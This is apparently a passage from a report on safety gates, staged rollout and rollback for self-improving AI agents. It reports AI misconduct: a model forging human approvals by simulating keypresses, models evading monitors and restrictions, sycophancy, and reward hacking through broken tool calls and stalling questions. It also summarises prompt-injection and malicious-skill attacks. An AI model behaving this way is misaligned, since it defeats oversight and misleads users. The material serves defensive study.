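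| Safeguard | Failures left on AgentDojo | Failures left on Agent Security Bench | Added seconds per AgentDojo task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 19 | 0 |
| Retesting the whole harness, as in SHE | 6 | 5 | 77.1 |
| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 103.9 |
| Monitoring linked items | 2 | 1 | 32.5 |

The monitor checked about a third of the actions on AgentDojo and a quarter on Agent Security Bench. It stopped almost as many failures as checking every action did, but it can't check a link that its map leaves out. It also used each benchmark's definition of a violation, whereas a refund company would have to write its own. A simpler defense for the bank account is to have a program work out who can now reach which account whenever either list changes, and show a person the difference.

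### The same model in different harnesses

A model's own safety record poorly predicts how safe the finished agent will be. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models across three harnesses (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes). In each of its 128 cases, the user wants something harmless, but a file, message or setting contains a planted instruction to do harm. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for the four models tested in all three harnesses.

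| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but in OpenClaw it was far less safe than MiniMax M3. Task success was a poor indicator of safety. Kimi K2.6 in OpenClaw completed 97.1% of the users' tasks, but 80.9% of the attacks on it succeeded. A customer who received the right refund would have no reason to suspect that the agent had also sent data to a stranger.

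Noticing an attack didn't reliably stop it. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw pointed out a specific security risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9% of runs. A gate should check what the agent did and give no credit for a warning alone.

In all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often while the agent was setting up connections, credentials and policies. The user has asked for the setup, so a planted instruction only has to change one setting in otherwise legitimate work. This is a concern for self-improving agents, which may routinely edit their own settings.

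Some attacks take effect only later. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced planted text through seven routes, including memory, skills, tools and summaries of earlier sessions. Typically, the agent saves the text, a new session or another boundary follows, and a harmless request then brings the text back. Removing any essential link in this chain reduced attack success from 25.8% to 2.5% or less. A test that covers one task and then resets the agent can't detect this kind of failure.

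They also scored each run by how far the attack got, from 100 if the agent never touched the planted text to 0 if the attack was completed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average was 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI, two widely used coding harnesses. In Claude Code, the score ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model. The best combination overall had the lowest score of all for attacks through skills, at 47.0, while another combination reached 70.0. An operator that relies heavily on skills should therefore look at that score before the average.

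### Skills from outside

Many skills come from strangers. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 different skills from public marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills. A skill can be harmful by design or because its author was careless, for example by leaving a password in a file. Loading a skill lets its text influence the agent and may also run its code.

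*MalSkillBench* (2026) lists three places where a skill can contain harmful content: the description that determines when the agent picks the skill, the written instructions, and the attached scripts. Ordinary software packages can also contain harmful scripts, but the instructions add a new risk, because a language model may follow a sentence that no virus scanner would recognize as a program. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 157 confirmed malicious skills with about four vulnerabilities each. Almost a fifth of those vulnerabilities were attempts to manipulate the agent's decisions, for instance by making it suppress security warnings.

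Scanners catch some of these skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes one that flagged 620 skills in public registries. Two researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, so more than a third of the flags were false alarms. Of the 400, 262 were previously unknown and came from three registries whose existing security checks had missed them. Nobody knows how many malicious skills both the scanner and those checks missed. Nearly 90% of the confirmed skills stole data, so limiting where an agent can send data would give some protection even against a skill that no scanner recognizes.

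Scanners often disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) found that most flagged skills had been flagged by only one scanner. Some scanners flagged a large share of all the skills, and looking at the rest of the software project helped to judge the alarms. An operator that accepts a skill if any scanner approves it will let too much through, while one that requires every scanner to approve may have few skills left to use. Comparing scanners may be impossible for some skills because reports are missing. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) found reports from all four scanners for only 386 of 1,082 skills listed on two marketplaces. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) offers a public dataset for studying the disagreements, with one registry's verdicts alongside the raw results of three scanners.

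Permissions limit the damage when scanning fails. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, give a simple rule: a skill may run only if

tools the skill declares ⊆ tools permitted for the current task

If a skill may request only the tools its task needs, a skill for drafting apologies that requests the payment tool would fail immediately. But this rule relies on the skill's declaration, so the runtime also has to block undeclared tools. Even then, a refund skill needs the payment tool, and the rule would allow wrong refunds as well as correct ones. Badhe and colleagues note that a skill can be only partly verified before use, which is why the runtime has to enforce permissions while the skill runs.

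The operator also needs to know who published a skill and whether it has changed since the tests. Many marketplaces only point to files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the publisher can edit them later. *Context Matters* recommends copies that cannot be changed, stronger checks of publishers' identities and clear records of origin. It also recommends retiring abandoned publisher names so that nobody else can take them over. An operator can keep its own copy of each approved skill and treat every update as a new candidate.

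### What a safety gate should contain

The gate should test the agent on requests it ought to refuse and score these separately from its ordinary work. Even a small set of them can reveal a collapse like SE-Agent's. If an agent refuses only 54.4% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is about 0.2%. Rare failures take far more tests to detect. An agent that complies with 1% of harmful requests still has about a 5% chance of refusing 300 in a row. For a refund agent, the set should include requests for other customers' details and for payments to the wrong person. It should also include similar but legitimate requests, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everyone.

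The tests should run with the memory and skills the agent will have when deployed. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents gather experience from ordinary web or household tasks, then tests their safety with the three most relevant memories in context. A gate can run similar tests using a copy of the live memory, with customers' personal details replaced. Some tests should also save something in one session and check its effects in the next. Comparing new versions with a fixed early version would reveal a slow decline in safety, as it would with bio-creep.

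Permission changes need their own review, even when they are part of a useful skill. Shao and colleagues recommend that a person review any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety limits. The reviewer should see what access the change would give, such as "this skill can now pay refunds to a new bank account", because the edit may be a single harmless-looking line. The program that calculates this access belongs in the protected layer.

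## Release, human approval and rollback

A candidate that has passed every offline check still hasn't dealt with real customers, so an operator can introduce it in stages. It first runs on copies of live requests, without affecting anyone. It then serves a small share of customers while the current version serves the rest, and the share grows as long as the results stay good. If they don't, the operator's software withdraws the candidate. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends offline validation followed by a gradual rollout, because a bad automatic update can affect every agent in production.

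### From copied traffic to full release

In the first stage, often called a shadow run, both versions of the refund agent receive each customer's message, but only the current version's reply is sent. The candidate version can look up the order in the real database, but its payment calls go to a stand-in that records them and pays nothing. Staff then read the cases where the two versions decided differently.

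A shadow run tests the candidate on what customers are asking about now, such as a promotion that began after the team wrote its tests. It also shows how the candidate handles malformed records and heavy traffic. But it becomes less realistic as a conversation goes on, because the customer sees only the current version's replies. If the candidate would ask for a photo of the meal and the current version doesn't, the customer never sends one, and the candidate has to continue without it.

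Replaying old conversations is simpler, since the candidate doesn't have to keep up with live traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI piloted the method as an extra check before it released GPT-5.4. The replay correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common 84% of the time, counting only cases where the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts also cover, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

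The predicted rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the replay predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system, which OpenAI can probably reduce.

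Replays help when models can recognize tests. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on the state of outside systems. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools in coding tasks. When that model had access to the original run, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%. A refund agent's tools may be easier to imitate because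 there are fewer of them.

Neither method shows how customers react to the candidate. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian bank, uses simulated customers to decide which candidates deserve a live trial, then uses the trial to settle small or unclear differences. The team compared 29 model configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations. In the live trial, the chosen model increased by 8.82 percentage points the share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction. Satisfaction matters here because an agent could also increase that share by discouraging customers from asking for help. The simulator generates the tools' replies, so faults in the bank's own systems can appear only in live use.

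| Stage | What it can reveal that offline tests can't | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic | New kinds of request, odd records, slow replies under load | Customers' reactions and the effects of real payments |
| Small share of customers | Complaints, failed payments, customers who give up | Most rare faults, and harm that takes months to appear |
| Wider release | Rarer faults, and customers telling one another which story gets a refund | Anything nobody measures |

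The operator has to choose the limits for automatic withdrawal before the release. The software might withdraw a candidate that pays 10% more per complaint than the current version over the same hours, or that ever refunds an order twice. Checks like those in MOSS, which confirm that the program is running, would detect neither problem. If the software compares the two versions every hour, it also needs an anytime-valid statistical test.

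Switching versions can interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. To avoid this, Ge and colleagues recount, Anthropic ran old and new versions of its research agent side by side and moved traffic over gradually. If the new version turns out to be harmful, letting it finish its conversations prolongs the harm, and handing them to staff may be better. A team may also have to build the gradual rollout itself. Microsoft's release workflow for Foundry opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, for an engineer to review, but the application team must write the software that sends a few sessions to the new version.

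### How rare faults escape a trial

If a fault occurs independently in a share p of tasks, the chance that it appears at least once in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 tasks.

Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 conversations a day. A trial on 1% of them covers 3,000 conversations in three days and exposes about three customers to the fault. A full release would expose about 100 customers a day.

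If a fault affects one task in 1,000, the chance of catching it at least once in 1,000 tasks is 63% when monitoring detects every case, but 39% when it detects only half. If the current version already has the same fault at a lower rate, a single case is weak evidence that the new version is worse. By the formula for comparing pass rates, with the same error rates as before, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 faults per 1,000 requires about 26,000 conversations with each version, which would take almost four weeks at 1% of traffic.

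A short trial can't rule out a rare fault, and if the fault is severe, even one occurrence may be too many. Payment limits and other controls have to cover such faults.

### Checks before a laboratory uses its own model

Before releasing a new model, AI companies often use it internally and give it access to their code. In 2026, they began to report a gate on this internal use in their system cards, which describe their tests of the model.

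With earlier models, Anthropic allowed internal use as soon as evaluations during training looked good enough. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it added a 24-hour testing window in which only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of internal agent tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They looked for attempts by the model to evade safeguards or underperform on purpose, tried to get it to steal its own weights, and replayed a week of real internal coding requests. They found no coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing wider use.

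Testing during the window missed the most concerning behaviors that Anthropic eventually saw. Only monitoring of internal use revealed them. Anthropic gives several reasons: the automated tester had trouble imitating very long runs, a small group of testers couldn't cover the variety of ordinary use, and the deadline encouraged a focus on blatant failures. The behaviors were also rare. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 comparable outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic still considers the window worth having and plans to repeat it. It also reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare misbehavior by a later model, Mythos 5.1.

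OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, which followed the Hugging Face incident. Before Astra became widely available inside the company as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment evaluations that could block its use and then go through a period of restricted deployment. Monitors cover all internal use of the model with tools and alert people who can stop a job. OpenAI paused jobs that didn't yet have these safeguards. In tests that deliberately encouraged evasion, OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks, so monitoring can't fully make up for a weak gate.

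### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A trial can be large enough and still measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. People, rather than an agent, designed and trained the update, but it went through the same kinds of checks that a self-improving agent would.

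According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the existing version. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, so it had to weigh the testers' vague warning against good test results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

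The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs ratings. If those ratings counted heavily in the test of this update, the test partly measured what the model had just been trained to produce, and adding more users would have made the result look more convincing without fixing that problem.

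The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. Even a fairly quick response therefore left many people using the faulty version for days.

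Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users who want to give feedback try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

Satisfaction scores have the same weakness for a refund agent, so someone should read a sample of the trial conversations and check them against the refund policy before the trial expands to a larger share of customers.

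### What human reviewers can judge

The expert testers at OpenAI noticed a problem that the metrics had missed, which is a good argument for human approval. But they had only one model to review, and they had time to talk to it. A self-improving agent can produce a new candidate every night, and a reviewer who sees dozens of them may approve them with little scrutiny.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of pressure at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

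| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so the lighter review caused no obvious collapse in quality. But that measure doesn't capture outages or code that becomes harder to maintain, and the evidence comes from one company.

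*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-made and human-made pull requests in the same open-source projects. It found that 71% of the AI-made ones received some review, against 65% of the human-made ones, but much of that review came from other AI agents. People took part in reviewing similar shares of each, about 30% of all AI-made pull requests and 31% of human-made ones. The main difference was that about a quarter of people's comments on AI-made changes were commands to an agent, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% on human-made changes. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much checking took place.

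Requests for approval of single actions have similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request hadn't given the user enough information to judge it. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it can authorize any code in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust.

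Writing rules in advance doesn't stop users from approving actions they never asked for if the rules send every decision back to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants first wrote rules for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went through, 133 of them because people approved them on the spot. The group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action individually. The experiment tested approval of actions rather than releases, but a release policy that sends every decision to a person would probably have the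 same weakness.

A reviewer of a new refund skill should see the old and new text side by side, the failed conversations that prompted the change, and the test cases it fixed and broke. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself, and the same is true of an edit. The approval request should also list any new access and state whether anyone can undo what the agent does with it. Occasionally planting a bad change would show whether reviewers are still reading the requests.

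The approval must go through a channel that the agent can't operate. Anthropic's monitoring caught an early version of Mythos Preview starting a second agent. The model also wrote a script that simulated a keypress whenever that agent asked for permission, so the record showed an approval that no person had given.

Reviewers have limited attention, so it makes sense to reserve human approval for changes to permissions, spending limits, the evaluator or the gate, and for any change that lets the agent do something irreversible. Minor changes, such as a clearer sentence in a skill for writing apologies, can go through the automatic gate, and a person can check a sample of them later.

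### Approving a class of changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a formal version of this division. The maker of an AI device would normally have to return to the regulator for each significant change. The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can get approval for planned changes in advance. The plan has three parts:

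- the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to market the device. The maker can then introduce the covered changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens also quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents don't create legally enforceable responsibilities.

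A company could write a similar plan for its refund agent. The plan might allow new wording in skills that can't pay refunds, as long as each candidate passes a named test suite and a three-day trial with 1% of customers. Any change that affects payments would fall outside the plan and need a person's approval. Reviewers would then spend more time on the plan and its exceptions and less on nightly edits.

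This works only if the plan is specific. A plan that allowed "improvements to customer service" would cover nearly everything. The plan should also limit the total change since the last full review, to prevent bio-creep. The agent must not decide which of its changes the plan covers, so that decision belongs in the protected layer.

### What rollback can't restore

Rollback restores only the saved parts of the agent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the outside world, which software can restore only in part. If a faulty refund agent serves customers for three days before operators roll it back, its messages are still in the customers' inboxes and its refunds are still in their accounts.

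The *saga pattern*, an old database technique, pairs each step of a long operation with a compensating action that counteracts it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents by requiring the rule that authorizes an action to also name its compensating action. For example, a company can cancel a pending refund, but once the customer has the money, the company can only ask for it back. The paper acknowledges that some effects have no compensation, and that compensation gets harder when several agents have acted on the same records.

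*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that lists the steps it will restore and marks the effects it can't automatically reverse. This helps because the person pressing the button might otherwise assume that everything will go back to normal.

Rollback can also cause new damage. If the agent pays a $28 refund and the operator then restores its state from before the payment, the restored agent has no record of the refund and issues it again. Because a model words its requests slightly differently each time, the payment system may not recognize the second request as a repeat. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent can also use a permission that someone has since revoked. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey provide any rollback mechanism.

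One defense is to keep a log of irreversible actions outside the part of the system that rollback restores. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems, including ACRFence and Planarian. After a restoration, ACRFence checks such a log and either reuses the recorded result or treats the work as an explicitly new branch. Planarian saves the local state and runs recorded compensating actions for remote changes, which works only if those actions exist and succeed. All of the systems still require checking what has already happened in outside services. For refunds, a payment program that blocks a second refund for the same order is a good safeguard whichever version of the agent is running.

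Memories are harder to roll back. During its three days, the faulty version may have saved a customer's new address along with a note that generous refunds earn good ratings. Deleting everything it saved would lose the address, but keeping it all would let the bad lesson influence the restored version. In MOSS, for example, restoring the old program leaves the new memories intact. Labeling each memory with the version that wrote it would at least let staff find the suspect ones and review them before the restored version reads them.

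The old version may also no longer work with systems and policies that have changed since it was replaced. If the shop raised its cancellation fee from $5 to $6 during those three days and the fee is written in the skill, restoring the old skill brings back the $5 fee. If the new version changed the format of the database, the old version may be unable to read it. Teams can catch such problems before a release by running the current version on records and memories that the candidate wrote in tests.

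### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Rollback starts after something has gone wrong. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for physical control systems in the 1990s, is designed to intervene earlier. It pairs an advanced controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a simple one that engineers understand and trust but that performs less well. A third component selects which one controls the system.

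Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If x is the present state and u is the command that the advanced controller proposes, the rule is roughly

use u if the next state, f(x, u), stays inside R; otherwise switch to the simple controller

For an aircraft, R might cover the combinations of speed and angle from which the simple controller can recover. The system has to switch to the simple controller before the aircraft leaves R, because afterward the simple controller may be unable to recover. The advanced controller can then contain serious faults without making the aircraft unsafe, as long as the engineers have calculated R correctly and the switch works. This also lets them replace the advanced controller while the system is running.

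A refund agent could have a similar arrangement. The language model would deal with customers, and a small fixed program would check each payment before it went out, while the state was still recoverable. If a payment exceeded the order's price or was a second refund, the program would block it and take over the case, either applying a few fixed rules or passing the customer to staff.

The comparison is limited because engineers can write equations for an aircraft's motion, but nobody has one that predicts whether a customer will act on bad advice. The fixed program can protect the company's money but can do little about a misleading answer. The previous version of the agent isn't a substitute for the simple controller either. It has a longer record than the candidate, but it's still an unverified language model and may share the candidate's fault.

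The fallback also needs enough capacity. Staff can easily take on a few difficult customers, but if a bad release makes the program hand over thousands of conversations in an hour, customers will wait a long time for a reply.

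## Agents that learn during live work

A fixed program can block a wrong payment, but the refund agent still has to learn about a promotion that began this morning. If it learns only in an offline stage, it can't do so until the next release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that this delay is a mistake for many agents. They think an agent should never stop learning if its world is too complex for it to master and it still receives a usable reward signal after release. They write about reinforcement learning, but much of their argument also applies to skills and memory.

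### The case for learning live

Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why a fixed agent may not be enough after release. The agent's own actions alter what it meets later, as when word of generous refunds brings in more claims. Seasons, markets and laws change. What the company wants from the agent may also change. And some situations never came up in training. A fixed agent is enough if the problem is small enough to solve completely, like checkers, which programs can already play perfectly.

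In 2021, Lyft began matching drivers to riders with an algorithm that kept learning from live results. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The system brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Before releasing it, Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate between two algorithms over set periods. Lyft therefore approved the way the system learns rather than approving each update.

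Live work also provides the most relevant evidence. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer partly in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is the hardest part to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that the model sometimes recognizes a fake environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on work for real customers avoids both problems, at least as long as the reward reflects what those customers want.

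Some lessons are useful only if the agent learns them during the task. A nightly review comes too late for a customer who is waiting for an answer. When Claude Opus 4.8 could rewrite its harness while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, it scored far higher than it did with a fixed harness.

### PILOT: a supervisor that steps in during the run

*PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects an agent while it works. A supervisor gives the task to one or more workers, which are separate sessions of the same model. A worker can report progress and carry on, or ask a question and wait for the reply. The supervisor can send guidance, which the worker reads on its next turn, or stop the worker altogether.

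In one run, a worker was writing code to split part of a neural network across several processors. Each processor added the same constant before the program summed their results, so the total counted it several times. The supervisor told the worker to add the constant once, after the sum. The finished program passed all 13 tests.

A correction like this lasts only until the task ends, so it isn't self-improvement in the sense used here. The self-improvement comes from the skills and notes that the supervisor saves. Any worker that starts after they are saved loads them, even within the same task, and no gate tests them first.

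Xiao and colleagues started every task with a fresh harness to measure the effect of steering alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the model GLM-5.1, PILOT solved 71.9% of tasks, compared with 65.7% for Pi, the harness it extends. But from the traces, they found that steering had clearly helped in only 2.3% of the successful runs, or about 1.7 points of the pass rate, which is roughly a quarter of PILOT's lead. Extra workers or chance may explain much of the rest. With Kimi-K2.6, steering helped in 10.6% of the successful runs, enough to account for PILOT's entire 4.4-point lead.

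They then had the system repeat the same 89 tasks for 20 more rounds, keeping skills from one round to the next.

| Model | First round | Best round | Gain in points | Fall in output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 66.3% | 80.9% | 14.6 | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.5% | 80.9% | 12.4 | 47.4% |

Taking the best of many rounds inflates any system's measured gain. If an unchanged agent's score varied with a standard deviation of two points, its best round would beat its first by nearly four points on average. Such variation can't easily explain the whole gain, because Pi improved by only 2.3 points on the same measure and OpenCode, another harness, by 7.9.

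The bigger limitation is that the tasks never changed. The agent's instructions were to save one skill per task, name it after the task and record the exact commands that had worked. The result shows that PILOT gets better and cheaper at jobs it has done before, but there were no held-out tasks to test whether it also improves on new ones.

The experiment was also less live than the design. Every task in a round started from its own copy of the same library, and after the round the experiment kept only the updates from runs that passed the benchmark's tests. A refund agent has no such test for identifying which conversations went well.

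Xiao and colleagues ran every task in an isolated container and measured pass rates, token use and the number of skills. They did not measure whether the saved skills made the agent more willing to do harm, or any other aspect of safety. This gap is serious because, in Shao and colleagues' memory experiments, strategies learned from ordinary software repair greatly weakened a coding agent's refusals.

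### Retraining every few hours

Cursor keeps the offline stage but shortens it. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Speed matters because the training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own recent behavior, so data from an older version soon becomes less useful.

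One Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of chances to make a suggestion, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was mostly fewer interruptions.

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. It collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the candidate on its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. For Composer 1.5, Cursor also compared versions on live traffic. The new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

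Live training still produced reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor found the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. A refund agent could similarly learn to put off risky decisions by repeatedly asking for more photographs of the meal.

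Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when the work isn't done. That is partly true, but users may also reward the wrong behavior, as when their ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In this case, it was monitoring that revealed the missing edits.

A five-hour cycle allows 33 candidates a week, so false acceptances and bio-creep can build up much faster than with slower releases. But a bad version can also be gone within hours.

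In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) present a system that stores live runs, uses them to train a small set of add-on weights, and loads the new weights into the running model. They describe no gate between training and use. They argue that realistic offline copies of complex environments cost too much to build, and that a real situation happens only once, so the agent has to learn as much as possible from each run.

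A prototype was tested on 100 simulated conversations in which another model tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model break its rules. The model followed its rules 27.2% of the time before training and 75.2% after training with the best method. Putting earlier examples in its context didn't help: it followed the rules 24.1% of the time.

The experiment also shows how such a system can fail. To get more from each run, the system trains on it repeatedly, but the run came from older weights. The training corrects for this with the ratio

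probability of the recorded reply under the current weights / its probability under the weights that wrote it

and limits the influence of replies whose ratio is far from 1. With one training method, reusing runs for up to 25 updates improved the results, but at 50 updates the training collapsed. Another method tolerated 50. In live service without a gate, customers would have been talking to the collapsed model.

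### Skills that start work on trial

A gate can also operate after a skill has entered use. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, give each skill one of four states and move it between them according to its record. They measure a skill's fitness as

fitness = successful tasks in which the agent loaded the skill / all tasks in which it loaded the skill

| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| Trial to active | 10 uses, whatever the results |
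| Active to stable | At least 30 uses and a fitness of 0.7 or more |
| Stable back to active | Fitness below 0.5 |
| Active to retired | Fitness below 0.4 after at least 20 uses, or 50 for the original skills |

The trial only delays a bad skill, because a skill that fails all ten times still becomes active. A useless new skill gets at least 20 uses before the system can retire it for low fitness. This does no harm in SkillForge's experiments, which used simulated household tasks, web shopping and question answering during training. A refund agent, however, could give 20 customers the wrong refund.

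Fitness can also be misleading, because it partly depends on how difficult the complaints are. A harmless skill for difficult complaints may score badly, and a useless skill for easy ones may become stable. The agent also loads up to six skills at once, and all of them get credit for a success. Ge, Wang and colleagues checked fitness by leaving out one skill at a time, and the results agreed with 93% of the decisions to retire a skill. This supports the retirement decisions but doesn't cover promotion.

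Removing the whole system of states lowered success from 78.4% to 72.6% on the shopping benchmark and from 92.4% to 89.8% on household tasks, though each figure comes from a single training run. Of the retired skills, 57.2% had once been stable. They helped the model early in training and held it back once it had improved. A skill that passes a gate may therefore stop being useful later, so its record in live use is worth tracking even if it passed every offline test.

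In *SKILL-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) separate a skill's instructions from the executable checks that test whether the agent followed them. For a refund skill, the instruction might be to look up the order before promising a refund, and the check would search the trace for that lookup. The agent can use new instructions at once, but a check becomes active only after validation.

The check may be too loose if a trace passes it but the task fails, or too strict if a trace fails it but the task succeeds. A language model then proposes a revision, and the system replays it on past traces. The revised check must agree with the real outcomes at least as often as the old one and must not reject a larger share of the successes. For evaluation, the system makes a read-only copy of the library, so each score belongs to one fixed version.

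On the household tasks, the full method succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% when the skill library never changed and 68.8% when the system added new skills without revising old ones. Without the replay test, the system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and success fell to 75.0%. These gaps probably overstate what the library contributes, because the model was also learning in each run. When Ma, Qian and colleagues kept the final model fixed and changed only the library, the model scored 78.6% with no skills, 89.0% with the original skills and 95.3% with the evolved ones.

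Skill-V's order of validation is a weakness for a live agent. A new skill's instructions affect customers' refunds immediately, and only the part that checks the result needs approval first. Skill-V also has no way to delete a bad skill, and its replay test relies on old traces, which may be wrong once the refund policy changes.

### Tay and Gödel Agent

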